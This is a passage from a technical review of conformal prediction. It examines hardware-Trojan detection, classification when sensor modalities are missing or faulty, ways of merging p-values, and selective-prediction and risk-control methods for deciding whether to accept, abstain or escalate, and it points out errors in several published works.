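On this reading, the conformal version gained one percentage point of accuracy by eliminating all false alarms, but it missed more than four times as many Trojans. A program that labeled every circuit Trojan-free would have been 85% accurate.

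This does not contradict the coverage guarantee, which applies to sets. A set that contains both "clean" and "evolved Trojan" correctly covers an evolved Trojan, but if the detector then reports only "clean", the user gets no warning. Reducing sets to single labels in some such way probably explains the result. A comparison in the PALETTE paper is consistent with this. At the 5% level, label-conditional calibration detected 10 evolved Trojans, while two other conformal methods detected 35 and 37. Vishwakarma and Rezaei describe the label-conditional method as "very strict", but if there were 61 evolved Trojans to find, it missed 51.

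### Rejecting on an empty set

PALETTE treats an empty set as "I don't know" and passes the circuit to a person, along with an explanation from LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input to see which features affect the answer. This is sound at a low error level. A circuit that fits no label may contain a new kind of Trojan, and at the 5% level, a known kind of circuit gets an empty set at most 5% of the time.

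The published example, however, uses a level of 50%. The circuit has p-values of 0.45 for "clean", 0.32 for "infected" and 0.23 for "evolved Trojan". None exceeds 0.5, so the prediction set is empty. But a highest p-value of 0.45 is ordinary, since about half of all true labels have a p-value below 0.5. A chip maker who used this level would send about half of all circuits to the engineers. At the 5% level, the same circuit has all three labels in its set, which shows that the actual problem is the classifier's inability to tell them apart.

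The three values also add up to exactly 1, which is true of a classifier's probabilities but not generally of p-values. This example makes it easy to mistake the rule for one about confidence scores below 0.5, as Tian and colleagues did.

An empty set also gives no protection against the attacker described above, whose Trojan looks like a clean circuit. That Trojan gets a high p-value for "clean" and a prediction set containing only that label. More generally, when a system should abstain depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

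### Ranking suspects by confidence

PALETTE sorts suspicious circuits by confidence, one minus the second-largest p-value, to decide which to examine first. Vishwakarma and Rezaei illustrate this with three circuits whose prediction sets at the 5% level contain only "evolved Trojan", with confidences of 0.88, 0.81 and 0.61. These values are impossible under their own definition, because a set with a single label at that level must have a confidence of at least 0.95. A confidence of 0.61, for example, means that the second-largest p-value is 0.39, so the set contains at least two labels.

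One circuit in their results has p-values of 0.653 for "clean" and 0.971 for "evolved Trojan", so both labels belong in the prediction set and the confidence is 0.347. The PALETTE paper lists only "evolved Trojan", with a confidence of 0.365. The thesis corrects the set but keeps the 0.365, and the table used for ranking in both works gives the circuit a confidence of 0.999. Such slips matter because an engineer would put this circuit at the top of the list or near the bottom, depending on the table.

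A more serious problem with ranking by confidence is that it can place a circuit with a Trojan too low when there are two Trojan labels. Suppose a circuit has p-values of 0.001 for "clean", 0.40 for "infected" and 0.50 for "evolved Trojan". It almost certainly contains a Trojan, but its confidence is only 0.60 because both Trojan labels have high p-values. Sorting by the p-value for "clean", lowest first, would put it near the top, just as a laboratory can sort compounds by their p-value for "inactive".

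A p-value doesn't measure how much harm a Trojan would do, although Vishwakarma and Rezaei present their ranking as one of severity. The system in *From Trigger to Impact* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a trigger, a payload and a target, and assigns an alarm level based on how complete this chain is and how critical the target is. A Trojan with a trigger that leaks data from an encryption circuit gets level 1, and one that alters a non-critical signal in a serial port gets level 2. The system identified what the Trojan does in 19 of 20 standard test cases. It has no error guarantee, so a chip maker might use p-values to decide which circuits are suspect and this kind of grading to decide which to investigate first.

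### Two corrections to the coverage claims

The PALETTE paper and the thesis contain the same two errors about the guarantee, and a reader who relied on either could set up the system incorrectly.

Prediction sets grow as α decreases, although both works state the opposite. PALETTE's results show this, with 1.04 labels per set at the 5% level and 0.10 at the 90% level. A chip maker who lowered α from 5% to 1% to get smaller sets would instead get more circuits with both labels and more work for the engineers, though fewer missed Trojans. The proof of the coverage theorem also reverses the rule for including labels, describing the set as the labels with p-values at or below the error level rather than above it.

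The other error, also in both works, is a corollary stating that the sets for n circuits all contain their true labels with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error level for one circuit. The proof beneath it gives the correct bound, 1 − nε, by the argument behind the Bonferroni correction. At the 5% level, this bound is 50% for ten circuits and zero for twenty. If the errors were independent, all twenty sets would contain their true labels about 36% of the time.

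One infected design can compromise a chip built from ten purchased designs, so the chip's maker needs a guarantee that covers all ten jointly. To have 95% confidence that all ten prediction sets contain the true label, the maker would compute each set at the 0.5% significance level. Excluding "infected" at that level requires at least 199 calibration Trojans, and PALETTE had 33.

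## Prediction with a missing or failed sensor

A system that recognises people by face and voice may receive a recording without sound. It can substitute a typical or generated voice, but that adds no evidence about who is speaking, so the classifier has less information than it had for the calibration recordings.

A cutoff calibrated on recordings with both face and sound does not guarantee coverage for a recording without sound, because a score based on the face alone is not exchangeable with scores based on both. Coverage can rise or fall. Suppose there are two labels and the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. Without sound, the classifier may give each label about 0.5, so the set includes both and coverage rises to 100%. Or it may keep giving one label 0.9 while being wrong 30% of the time, so coverage falls to 70%.

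*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) measured the effect of missing inputs on tasks that predict a number, with a target of 95% coverage. Azizi trained a model on all the inputs, then blanked out some of them in the test examples and kept the original cutoff. Azizi also computed a second cutoff from calibration examples with the same inputs blanked out. The datasets included IMDB-WIKI, a collection of portraits with ages, and 11,105 Swiss rental listings.

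| Missing input | Coverage, original cutoff | Coverage, matched cutoff | Change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits: text | 95.0% | 95.0% | +0.6% |
| Portraits: image | 75.9% | 95.3% | +123% |
| Rentals: text | 90.7% | 94.2% | +21% |
| Rentals: image | 86.6% | 94.2% | +41% |
| Rentals: text and image | 79.0% | 94.6% | +71% |

The loss depends on how much the model relied on the missing input. Azizi also tried a single cutoff for all the incomplete versions. On the portraits, it covered 99.8% of cases without text, which was too cautious, and 93.4% of cases without images, which was too lax.

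Calibration examples often have missing inputs too. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that overall coverage still holds if inputs go missing in the same way in calibration and new cases, and the same method fills them in. But as with rare classes, coverage can be good on average and poor in one group. Zaffran and colleagues argue that a patient should not get a less reliable prediction because a device failed, so they aim for the target coverage within each missingness pattern, meaning each combination of present and absent inputs.

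### Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion

Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, pursues the same aim for classifiers with a method called Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion (MCCF). It has four parts:

1. During training, each modality of each example disappears at random, though never all of them at once. This modality dropout teaches the network to classify from any combination. The design calls for a dropout rate of 50%, but the runs on real data used 20% or 30%.
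2. For each modality, a separate output layer gives every label a non-negative amount of evidence. With K labels and total evidence E, the modality's vacuity, a measure of ignorance, is K/(E + K). It equals 1 when there is no evidence. Another output layer does the same for the network's fused representation.
3. A Dempster-Shafer rule combines these estimates. If two sources give a label evidence a and b, the result is a + b + ab/K. An absent modality has b = 0, which leaves a unchanged. The label's probability is its combined evidence plus 1, divided by the total evidence plus K.
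4. The nonconformity score is one minus this probability, plus a constant λ times the combined vacuity. MCCF compares it only with calibration examples that have the same pattern of present modalities.

Suppose there are three candidates, and the face gives Ana 6 units of evidence, Ben 1 and Carla none. Without a voice, Ana's probability is 7/10 = 0.70 and the vacuity is 3/10. If the voice adds 3 units for Ana, her evidence becomes 6 + 3 + 18/3 = 15, her probability rises to 16/19 = 0.84, and the vacuity falls to 0.16. (This leaves out the fused layer's estimate.)

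Vacuity does not measure disagreement. If the face provides 99 units of evidence for Ana and the voice provides 99 for Ben, each source has a vacuity of 0.03, and combining them lowers it to 0.015. The combined probabilities do reflect the conflict, with Ana and Ben tied at about 0.5.

When λ is positive, the vacuity term in the score also has an odd effect. Among recordings with the same pattern, those about which the network has less evidence get smaller prediction sets. The term is the same for every label of a recording, so higher vacuity raises all the label scores, and more labels exceed the cutoff and are excluded. This does not affect coverage.

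Coverage is at least 1 − α within each pattern of missing inputs, just as label-conditional calibration guarantees it within each label. Moayedikia presents this as a result of integrating calibration into the architecture, but acknowledges that the guarantee comes only from the calibration step after training. Any classifier that accepts incomplete inputs could use the same step. The design also penalizes large prediction sets during training, but the runs on real data did not use this penalty.

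### The cost of a group for each pattern

With M modalities, there are 2^M − 1 patterns of missing data, not counting the one in which everything is missing. When each pattern is calibrated separately, a prediction set can exclude a label only if its pattern has at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples. Four modalities make 15 patterns, and at α = 0.05 each needs at least 19 examples, or 285 in total.

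With 19 examples, the cutoff is the largest of their scores, and true coverage has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across calibration sets. Moayedikia recommends about 100 examples per group, or 1,500 for four modalities, which reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 points. Such totals assume that the examples are spread evenly across groups. If a pattern occurs in 1% of cases, collecting 19 examples of it takes about 1,900 cases. Groups that are too small can be merged with similar patterns, but the guarantee then applies only to the merged group.

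Using complete calibration examples greatly reduces the number of examples needed. To judge a recording without sound, the user deletes the sound from the complete examples and recalculates their scores, as Azizi did. The same 19 complete examples can then serve all 15 patterns, because each pattern has its own separate guarantee. Zaffran and colleagues call this missing data augmentation. The method can also use a calibration example with missing inputs, as long as the new case lacks those inputs too.

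If a calibration example lacks an input that the new recording has, such as the face, one version of the method discards the example. Another keeps it and hides that input in the new recording too, for that comparison only. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) proves that a general form of the second version has coverage of at least 1 − 2α within each pattern of missing inputs, provided that which inputs are missing is unrelated to the case.

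### Coverage with and without the missing inputs

Moayedikia tested MCCF with a 90% target on one artificial dataset and three real ones. AVMNIST pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. CMU-MOSEI has text, audio and video features for classifying sentiment into seven levels. UR-FUNNY has the same three modalities, taken from TED talks, for detecting humour. Moayedikia chose at random which modalities to remove from each test example. The comparison method used the same kind of network with a single cutoff. The table gives averages over five runs.

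| Dataset | Cutoff | Coverage, complete inputs | Coverage, incomplete inputs | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | Single | 89.3% | 66.7% | 1.79 of 10 |
| AVMNIST | Per pattern | 89.3% | 88.9% | 5.65 of 10 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Single | 87.9% | 94.3% | 4.55 of 7 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Per pattern | 88.6% | 89.6% | 4.72 of 7 |
| UR-FUNNY | Single | 90.2% | 95.1% | 1.83 of 2 |
| UR-FUNNY | Per pattern | 90.7% | 90.1% | 1.72 of 2 |

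MCCF's average coverage for each pattern of available modalities ranged from 88.1% to 90.7% on CMU-MOSEI and from 87.7% to 92.2% on UR-FUNNY. On the artificial data, which had four modalities and 15 patterns, it ranged from 85.6% to 94.7%. Each of those 15 patterns had only about 33 test examples per run, so chance would produce a spread of that size.

The gap between complete and incomplete inputs was 56 times smaller with MCCF than with the single cutoff on AVMNIST, 8 times smaller on UR-FUNNY and 7 times smaller on CMU-MOSEI. These ratios are unreliable because MCCF's gaps, between 0.4 and 0.9 points, are small enough to be mostly noise. On UR-FUNNY, the gap within a single run averaged 3.2 points for MCCF and about 4.9 for the single cutoff.

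The single cutoff probably failed because it was calibrated only on complete inputs, although Moayedikia blames averaging over a mix of patterns. A cutoff calibrated on the same mix as the test examples would cover about 90% of them overall, even if coverage varied between patterns. The single cutoff covered 74.2% on AVMNIST, 93.4% on CMU-MOSEI and 94.4% on UR-FUNNY, but close to 90% of complete inputs on all three. If it was calibrated only on complete inputs, the experiment is good evidence against reusing such a cutoff, but it exaggerates the advantage over a single cutoff calibrated on mixed examples.

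MCCF's sets are large. Including each label at random 90% of the time would also give 90% coverage, with an average of 9 labels per set on AVMNIST, 6.3 on CMU-MOSEI and 1.8 on UR-FUNNY. MCCF's sets on UR-FUNNY are only slightly smaller, at 1.72 labels. The classifiers are weak there, with 58% accuracy on a two-way choice, and calibration cannot add information missing from the inputs. Adding the evidence layers did not measurably reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

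MCCF also reports each modality's vacuity, which is meant to show the user which missing input to collect. On UR-FUNNY, the combined vacuity was 0.065 to 0.092 with text and about 0.19 without it, and accuracy was higher with text. On CMU-MOSEI, however, adding the other two modalities to text lowered the vacuity from 0.242 to 0.173 but left accuracy at 45.3%. Part of any such drop comes from the combination rule, because adding a source can only add evidence.

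### Merging only the p-values that are present

A system with a separate model and calibration set for each modality can leave out the p-value of a missing one. With both face and voice present, Bonferroni gave Ana a combined p-value of 0.08, which kept her in the prediction set at the 5% level. If the microphone fails, only the face p-value of 0.04 remains, and she is excluded. Losing a sensor can therefore make the set smaller, because the correction for using two sensors no longer applies.

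Combining per-modality p-values needs no separate calibration for each pattern of missing modalities. With k modalities present, Bonferroni can exclude a label if each modality has at least k/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 79 for four modalities at the 5% level. An incomplete example can be used to calibrate every modality it contains. The difference in calibration data needed grows quickly with the number of modalities. Ten modalities need ten calibration sets of at least 199 examples, whereas calibrating by pattern needs 1,023 groups of at least 19.

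The merging rule has to allow for the worst possible dependence among the p-values, and it cannot use interactions between modalities. Recalibrating the merged value would help, but its distribution depends on which p-values went into it, so each pattern of missing sensors would again need its own cutoff. Moayedikia's baselines do not include merged p-values, so it is unclear which approach gives smaller prediction sets.

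### When the absence depends on the case

Suppose a station identifies birds with a camera and a microphone, and the microphone fails in storms, when the photographs are also blurred. Storms account for a tenth of all cases. The camera's p-value for the true species is at most 0.05 in 15% of storm cases and 3.9% of the others, or about 5% overall, so it is valid on average. But the camera works alone only in storms, so when it does, its prediction sets at the 5% level leave out the true species 15% of the time. A Bonferroni correction does not fix this, because it allows any dependence between p-values but requires each one to be valid, and the camera's is not valid in storms.

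Deleting the sound from complete calibration examples fails for the same reason, because those examples all come from calm weather. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even when the gaps in calibration examples are filled perfectly, coverage for a pattern of missing data can fall short of the target by at most twice the total variation distance between cases with that pattern and all cases. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the two populations. At a distance of 0.1, a 95% target guarantees only 75% coverage, although the bound may be loose. The paper's remedy gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the cases with the pattern, and depends on estimating those weights well.

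Calibration by pattern handles storms if the group without sound consists of real storm recordings, even if the missing sound is itself a clue to the species. Calibration examples must lose their inputs for the same reasons as new examples, and as often in each kind of case. Moayedikia deleted inputs at random, which does not test this. Azizi points out that if the reasons for missing inputs change, the user has to collect new calibration data.

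For rare patterns, there may be no good solution. Zaffran and colleagues proved that a method that guarantees coverage within every pattern for every possible distribution must include each label with probability at least 1 − α − q√(n + 1) for a pattern with probability q, where n is the number of labelled examples. With 999 examples, α = 0.05 and a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 cases, that is 92%, so the sets are almost uninformative. The argument resembles the one against guaranteeing coverage for every exact set of measurements. Informative sets become possible if one assumes both that absence is unrelated to the inputs and that it reveals nothing more about the label, but neither assumption is enough alone.

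A weaker guarantee is also possible. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees coverage for each missing modality, whatever else is missing. With four modalities, this requires four guarantees instead of one for each of the 15 combinations of missing modalities. The method fits a cutoff that varies with the input and includes an unrestricted adjustment for each missing modality, which brings the error rate among cases lacking that modality down to α. Coverage can still be too low when two sensors, such as the camera and the microphone, fail together. A variant gives exact coverage for each combination of missing modalities that appears in the calibration set, but its guarantee is only approximate for unseen combinations.

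### A sensor that is present but wrong

A microphone that records only static still counts as present, so none of these methods detects the failure. Evidence-based classifiers like MCCF should assign such an input a vacuity near 1, but they do so imperfectly. On a collection of bird photographs with text descriptions, a modality replaced with random noise typically received a vacuity between 0.7 and 1.0, and its remaining evidence could still affect the result.

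A technique called evidence filtering uses p-values to find such inputs. Here the p-value tests whether a reading looks normal and has nothing to do with any label. For each modality, the filter takes the vacuities of a validation set and finds the level that about 95% of them do not exceed. If a new reading's vacuity is higher, the filter multiplies its evidence by 0.05 before fusion, so the reading keeps a little influence. (The published formula for the p-value counts the validation readings with lower vacuity, which would flag the most confident readings. The cutoff itself points the right way.)

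The table shows accuracy under the same Dempster-Shafer rule that MCCF uses, with strong random noise in half of the inputs.

| Dataset | Clean, no filter | Noisy, no filter | Noisy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.1% | 65.3% | 83.8% |
| Scenes | 70.5% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Objects | 98.8% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 75.8% | 78.3% |
| Faces | 97.7% | 88.1% | 91.5% |
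| Web images | 57.8% | 37.0% | 40.6% |

On clean inputs, the filter changed accuracy by less than one point. With noise, it recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on the bird dataset, but only two to four points on the others. The bird dataset is the only one with distinct modalities, while the others use several sets of features computed from the same images. The gain also depended on α. With a rule that averages the evidence, the filter raised accuracy on the noisy object dataset by 23.5 points at α = 0.05 but by only 0.1 points at α = 0.01.

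The filter guarantees only that a working sensor has at most a 5% chance of wrongly losing its weight, if it behaves as it did on the validation set. With six modalities, this can happen to at least one of them in up to 30% of normal cases. The filter is not guaranteed to catch a broken sensor. The published proof is presented as showing control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the accepted readings, but it defines a mistake as an accepted reading with vacuity above the cutoff. The filter never accepts such readings, so this rate is zero by definition, however many sensors are broken. For example, the filter accepts a clear recording of the wrong person because its vacuity is normal.

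The filter also doesn't guarantee coverage. If the user applies it to the calibration examples as well, prediction sets keep their coverage for working sensors but not for broken ones. Treating "flagged" as another missingness pattern doesn't solve this. Among 380 calibration recordings from a working microphone, the filter would flag about 19. That is enough to calibrate a separate group at the 5% level, but unusual recordings from a working microphone are a poor guide to recordings from a broken one.

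Merging p-values offers a safer way to use the filter. When the filter flags a modality, the user drops that p-value but still multiplies the smallest remaining one by the original number of modalities. If all the sensors work, dropping a p-value cannot lower the merged result, so the error rate stays within α. If a sensor is broken and the filter catches it, the remaining p-values still give a valid result as long as the failure is unrelated to the case. If the filter misses it, the sensor's noise may fit every label badly and leave the prediction set empty, which at least alerts the user.

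## From p-values to a decision: accept, abstain or escalate

A car's camera photographs a traffic sign many times as the car approaches. The car then has to act on the sign or warn the driver that it cannot read it. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, built a classifier for this choice. It treats successive frames much as other systems treat modalities, and has five steps:

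1. A siamese network, which is trained on pairs of images to place signs of the same kind close together, turns the frame into a point in space.
2. The nonconformity score of a label is the distance from this point to the centre of the label's training points, divided by the distance to the nearest centre of another label.
3. Ranking the score against the calibration scores gives each label a p-value.
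4. A merging function combines each label's p-values over the last two to nine frames.
5. The label with the largest merged p-value is the candidate answer. The system computes a × credibility + b × confidence, accepts the candidate if the result exceeds a threshold, and otherwise raises an alarm.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested the method on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes and videos of 30 frames. They measured calibration by the average gap between permitted and actual error rates, for permitted rates from 0.1% to 20%. With a single frame, the gap was 4.2 percentage points, and there were more errors than permitted. The table gives the gap in percentage points after merging p-values.

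| Merging rule | 2 frames | 5 frames | 9 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 8.6 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Stouffer | 12.6 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Twice the mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Maximum | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Product, recalibrated | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Minimum, recalibrated | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The permitted error rate averages 10%, so a rule that never erred would have a gap of 10 points, and any larger gap means the rule made too many errors. With nine frames, Stouffer's rule apparently left the true sign out of about 39% of sets. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so independence is a particularly poor assumption here.

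The published gap for Bonferroni, 21.6 points with nine frames, cannot be right. The minimum p-value corrected for independence had a gap of 1.6 points in the same test. Bonferroni never excludes a label that the independence-corrected rule keeps, so its gap could not exceed about 12 points. The experiment probably did not multiply the minimum p-value by the number of frames.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos attribute the errors of the single-frame version to dependence between frames. But dependence among the test frames would make the error rate less stable without raising its average. The calibration frames may have come from the same videos as the training frames, which would make the calibration scores too small for the test videos, since those were new to the network. The recalibration used separate videos, so it could correct this problem as well as the dependence.

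Merging also improved the decisions. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the error rate among accepted frames was 1.1% with one frame, 0.7% with two and 0.3% with nine. The four recalibrated rules performed similarly. Boursinos and Koutsoukos plot the error rate against the share of frames decided but do not choose a threshold, so there is no single figure for how many signs the system decides. A user can choose a threshold from the curve, but the curve only estimates the error rate and does not guarantee it. Waiting for nine frames takes nearly a third of a 30-frame approach.

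### What one label, several labels or none can support

High credibility with high confidence favours accepting the label. High credibility with low confidence means at least two labels fit, and low credibility means none does. Credibility and confidence cannot both be low, because the second-largest p-value is never larger than the largest.

If a prediction set contains only one label, the case for acting on that label is as strong as the evidence against the others. The label may still fit badly, so a careful user also checks its p-value.

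A set with several labels can still be enough to decide what to do. If it contains "infected" and "evolved Trojan", the chip maker holds the circuit back either way. If the labels call for different actions, the user can see from the set which possibilities the next measurement has to distinguish. Such sets often contain the true label when the top label is wrong. They did so in 79.7% of these cases in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of cancer models.

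A prediction set may be empty because the object resembles no known class or because α is too large. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) ran split conformal prediction on breast tumour records at α = 0.2, and the sets averaged 0.81 labels, so at least 19% of the tumours had an empty set. Sets built directly from a Bayesian model's probabilities averaged 1.05 labels and contained the true label 98.9% of the time. The tumours were therefore not hard to classify, and the conformal sets were empty because α was too large.

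Credibility separates the two explanations. An object with a credibility of 0.15 has an empty set at the 20% level but is quite ordinary, whereas one with a credibility of 0.001 is strange at any sensible level. (This is why PALETTE's rule of rejecting on an empty set made sense at 5% and not at 50%.)

The number of empty sets can also reveal a change in the data. At the 5% level, at most 5% of objects from known classes should get an empty set, so if 120 of 1,000 new circuits get one, the circuits have probably changed since calibration.

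### When the modalities disagree

Fisher's rule left the prediction set empty when a face and a voice pointed firmly to different people. Both Fisher's rule and Bonferroni also give an empty set if a circuit's graph gives "clean" a p-value of 0.60 and "infected" 0.01, and its table of features gives the reverse. Twice the mean is 0.61 for both labels, so the prediction set under that rule contains both. The same conflict therefore looks like an unfamiliar input under Fisher's rule and Bonferroni, but like an ambiguous one under twice the mean.

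The merged result can also hide the conflict completely:

| | "Clean" | "Infected" | Set at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.60 | 0.001 | {clean} |
| Table | 0.04 | 0.50 | {infected} |
| Merged by Fisher | 0.11 | 0.004 | {clean} |
| Merged by Bonferroni | 0.08 | 0.002 | {clean} |

A user who sees only the merged p-values would release this circuit with more than 99% confidence, although the tabular data alone indicate a Trojan. The graph-based prediction could be correct, but a Trojan designed to leave the wiring looking normal would produce the same pattern.

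The remedy is to keep a separate set for each modality and escalate when the two sets have no label in common. By the union bound, this rule would escalate at most 10% of ordinary circuits if each set is built at the 5% level.

### Why coverage does not limit the errors among decisions

Researchers on selective prediction describe a system by two numbers, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines compactly. Participation is the share of cases in which the system answers. Selective risk is its average loss, such as its error rate, in those cases. (Many papers call participation "coverage", which is a different thing from the coverage of a prediction set.)

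The rows below show one possible outcome when a detector with exactly 95% coverage in each class and no empty prediction sets tests 1,000 circuits, 20 of them infected.

| | {clean} | {infected} | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 clean circuits | 900 | 49 | 31 |
| 20 infected circuits | 1 | 15 | 4 |

The prediction sets omit "clean" for 49 of the clean circuits (5%), and each of these circuits gets the set {infected}. Fifteen Trojans get the same set, so 49 of the 64 "infected" verdicts (77%) are wrong, even though label-conditional coverage is exactly at the guaranteed level. Only one of the 901 "clean" verdicts is wrong.

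The guarantee limits how often the prediction set is wrong for circuits of a given true class. The chip maker sees only the verdict and needs to know how often that verdict is wrong. Clean circuits are so common that 5% of them outnumber all the Trojans, and 77% of the flagged circuits are clean. Whether that matters depends on what the chip maker does next. Inspecting 64 circuits to find 15 Trojans is a good use of an engineer's time, but cancelling contracts with 64 suppliers on this evidence would be a serious mistake.

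For a given overall error rate, selective risk rises as the detector abstains more often. With two labels and no empty sets, every error is a single-label verdict, so the error rate among these verdicts is the overall error rate divided by participation. In the table, 50 of the 965 verdicts are wrong, or 5.2%. If the detector decided only a fifth of the circuits and still erred on 5% of all circuits, a quarter of its verdicts would be wrong.

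### Limiting the errors among accepted cases

The simplest way to bound the selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, is to fix the acceptance rule, apply it to fresh labelled examples and count the errors among those it accepts. If there are no errors among 299 independent accepted examples, the selective risk is below 1% with 95% confidence. Choosing the best of many thresholds requires a stricter test for each.

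Conformal methods can do the same for whole sets, provided that selection preserves exchangeability. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) shows that it does if the selection rule treats the calibration examples and the new object alike. Every order of the accepted examples is then still equally likely, as within a group in Mondrian conformal prediction. Accepting an object whenever its ordinary prediction set has one label does not treat them alike, because that set depends on the calibration labels but not on the new object's label.

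Their method works in two stages. It first ranks all n + 1 objects by the classifier's confidence and accepts the top share, say 70%. It then calibrates only on the m accepted calibration examples, making the sets just large enough that the total loss on these examples is at most about (m + 1)α − 1. The expected loss among accepted objects is then at most α. (The published formula rounds (m + 1)α up, which can let the loss exceed α by as much as 1/(m + 1). Rounding down, or not at all, avoids this.)

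The exact version has to redo the selection for every new object. A faster version computes its thresholds once and adds safety margins, so that the guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets. On CIFAR-10, with 70% participation and a 10% target, the faster version had an error rate of 9.6% among accepted images. This is suspiciously high, because with 10,000 calibration images the published margins would hold the error rate to about 7.7%. The experiment probably left out part of the correction. The prediction sets averaged about 2.5 of the ten labels, so an accepted image may still have more than one possible label. Rejected images have no guarantee.

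*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses e-values to handle any loss between 0 and 1. For each new case, the method constructs a non-negative number E from the calibration data such that the expected value of EL is at most 1, where L is the case's unknown loss. The system acts when E is at least 1/α. Since αE is at least 1 whenever the system acts, the loss it incurs is at most αEL, whose expected value is at most α.

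This limits the loss averaged over all cases, including those on which the system abstains. With 1,000 circuits and α = 5%, it allows 50 expected errors even if the system acts on only 100 circuits. To limit the loss per accepted case, the system can act on R of the m cases only if each of those R has an e-value of at least m/(αR). An accepted case with e-value E and loss L then contributes at most αEL/m to the average loss among the R, and the m contributions add up to at most α in expectation.

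If each error has a loss of 1, this second quantity is the false discovery rate, which users can also control with p-values. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and acts on the k cases with the smallest p-values. *SAFER* (2025), a multimodal model that recommends treatments, uses conformal p-values this way. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid for outlier detection when the p-values share one calibration set, which covers testing circuits against "clean".

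If we want to accuse 15 of the 1,000 circuits and keep the average share of false accusations to at most 10%, those 15 circuits must have p-values for "clean" of at most 0.0015. P-values that small require at least 666 clean calibration circuits, which a chip maker can probably find. We would then expect fewer than two false accusations, compared with 49 at the 5% level, but we might also catch fewer Trojans.

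A limit on selective risk can still let many Trojans through. If the system may err on 1% of its "clean" verdicts and issues 900 of them, it may release nine of the 20 Trojans, whereas label-conditional coverage of 95% allows one. A chip maker who fears missed Trojans therefore needs label-conditional coverage for the infected class, and one who fears false accusations needs a limit on selective risk. Neither guarantee covers how often the system will answer, so *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies the acceptance rate and the usefulness of the decisions together with the risk.

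### Choosing α by the price of an error

Label-conditional calibration lets the chip maker set a separate error level for each class. Lowering the level for "infected" releases fewer Trojans but keeps "infected" in the sets of more clean circuits, and an engineer has to inspect those. The best level depends on the price of a released Trojan and the price of an inspection. In this invented example, an inspection costs 1 unit:

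| Error level for "infected" | Trojans released, of 20 | Inspections | Total cost if a released Trojan costs 100 | Total cost if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 100 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 1 | 160 | 260 | 1,160 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 400 | 420 | 600 |

The error level with the lowest total cost moves from 5% to 1% as missed Trojans become more expensive. It also depends on how common Trojans are and how quickly the number of inspections grows as the level falls, so a tenfold increase in the cost of a missed Trojan does not imply a tenth of the error level. The 1% level also needs at least 99 calibration Trojans, and the user has to compare the levels on separate examples.

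Conformal risk control replaces the error count with a graded loss, which must lie between 0 and 1 and must not increase as the prediction set grows. A user could assign a loss of 1 for omitting a Trojan's label and 0.1 for omitting "clean" from a clean circuit's set. The method enlarges the sets until the total loss on n calibration examples, plus 1, is at most α(n + 1). The expected loss on a new object is then at most α, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states.

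The added 1 is the largest loss the new object could have. If the user knew the object's true loss and used it instead, the rule would treat all n + 1 objects alike. Their average loss would then be at most α, and so would the new object's expected loss. Using 1 in place of the true loss can only make the sets larger, which never increases the loss.

The expected loss is again an average over all objects. With 999 calibration circuits and α = 1%, the total loss may reach 9, so the detector could miss nine of about 20 Trojans and stay within the limit. Calibrating the loss on infected circuits alone prevents this.

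*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification* suggests linking risk control to abstention through a loss that penalises both errors and abstaining. But larger sets mean fewer errors and more abstentions, so such a loss can rise as the set grows, which the standard guarantee does not allow. The user therefore has to weigh the burden of large sets separately. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) used risk control to list a patient's possible diseases. It found that this missed fewer diseases but often produced many false positives, and settled on α = 0.45.

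### Acting on the worst case in the set

A rule for turning a set into an action is to look up each action's worst result over the labels in the set, then take the action whose worst result is best. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, illustrate it with chest X-rays and these utilities, where higher is better:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
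|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set is {normal}, the rule takes no action. If it is {normal, COVID-19}, the worst results for the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule picks the action with the 4, which is to order more tests. If it is {COVID-19}, the rule chooses quarantine. Escalation needs no separate rule because it is one of the actions and is scored like the others.

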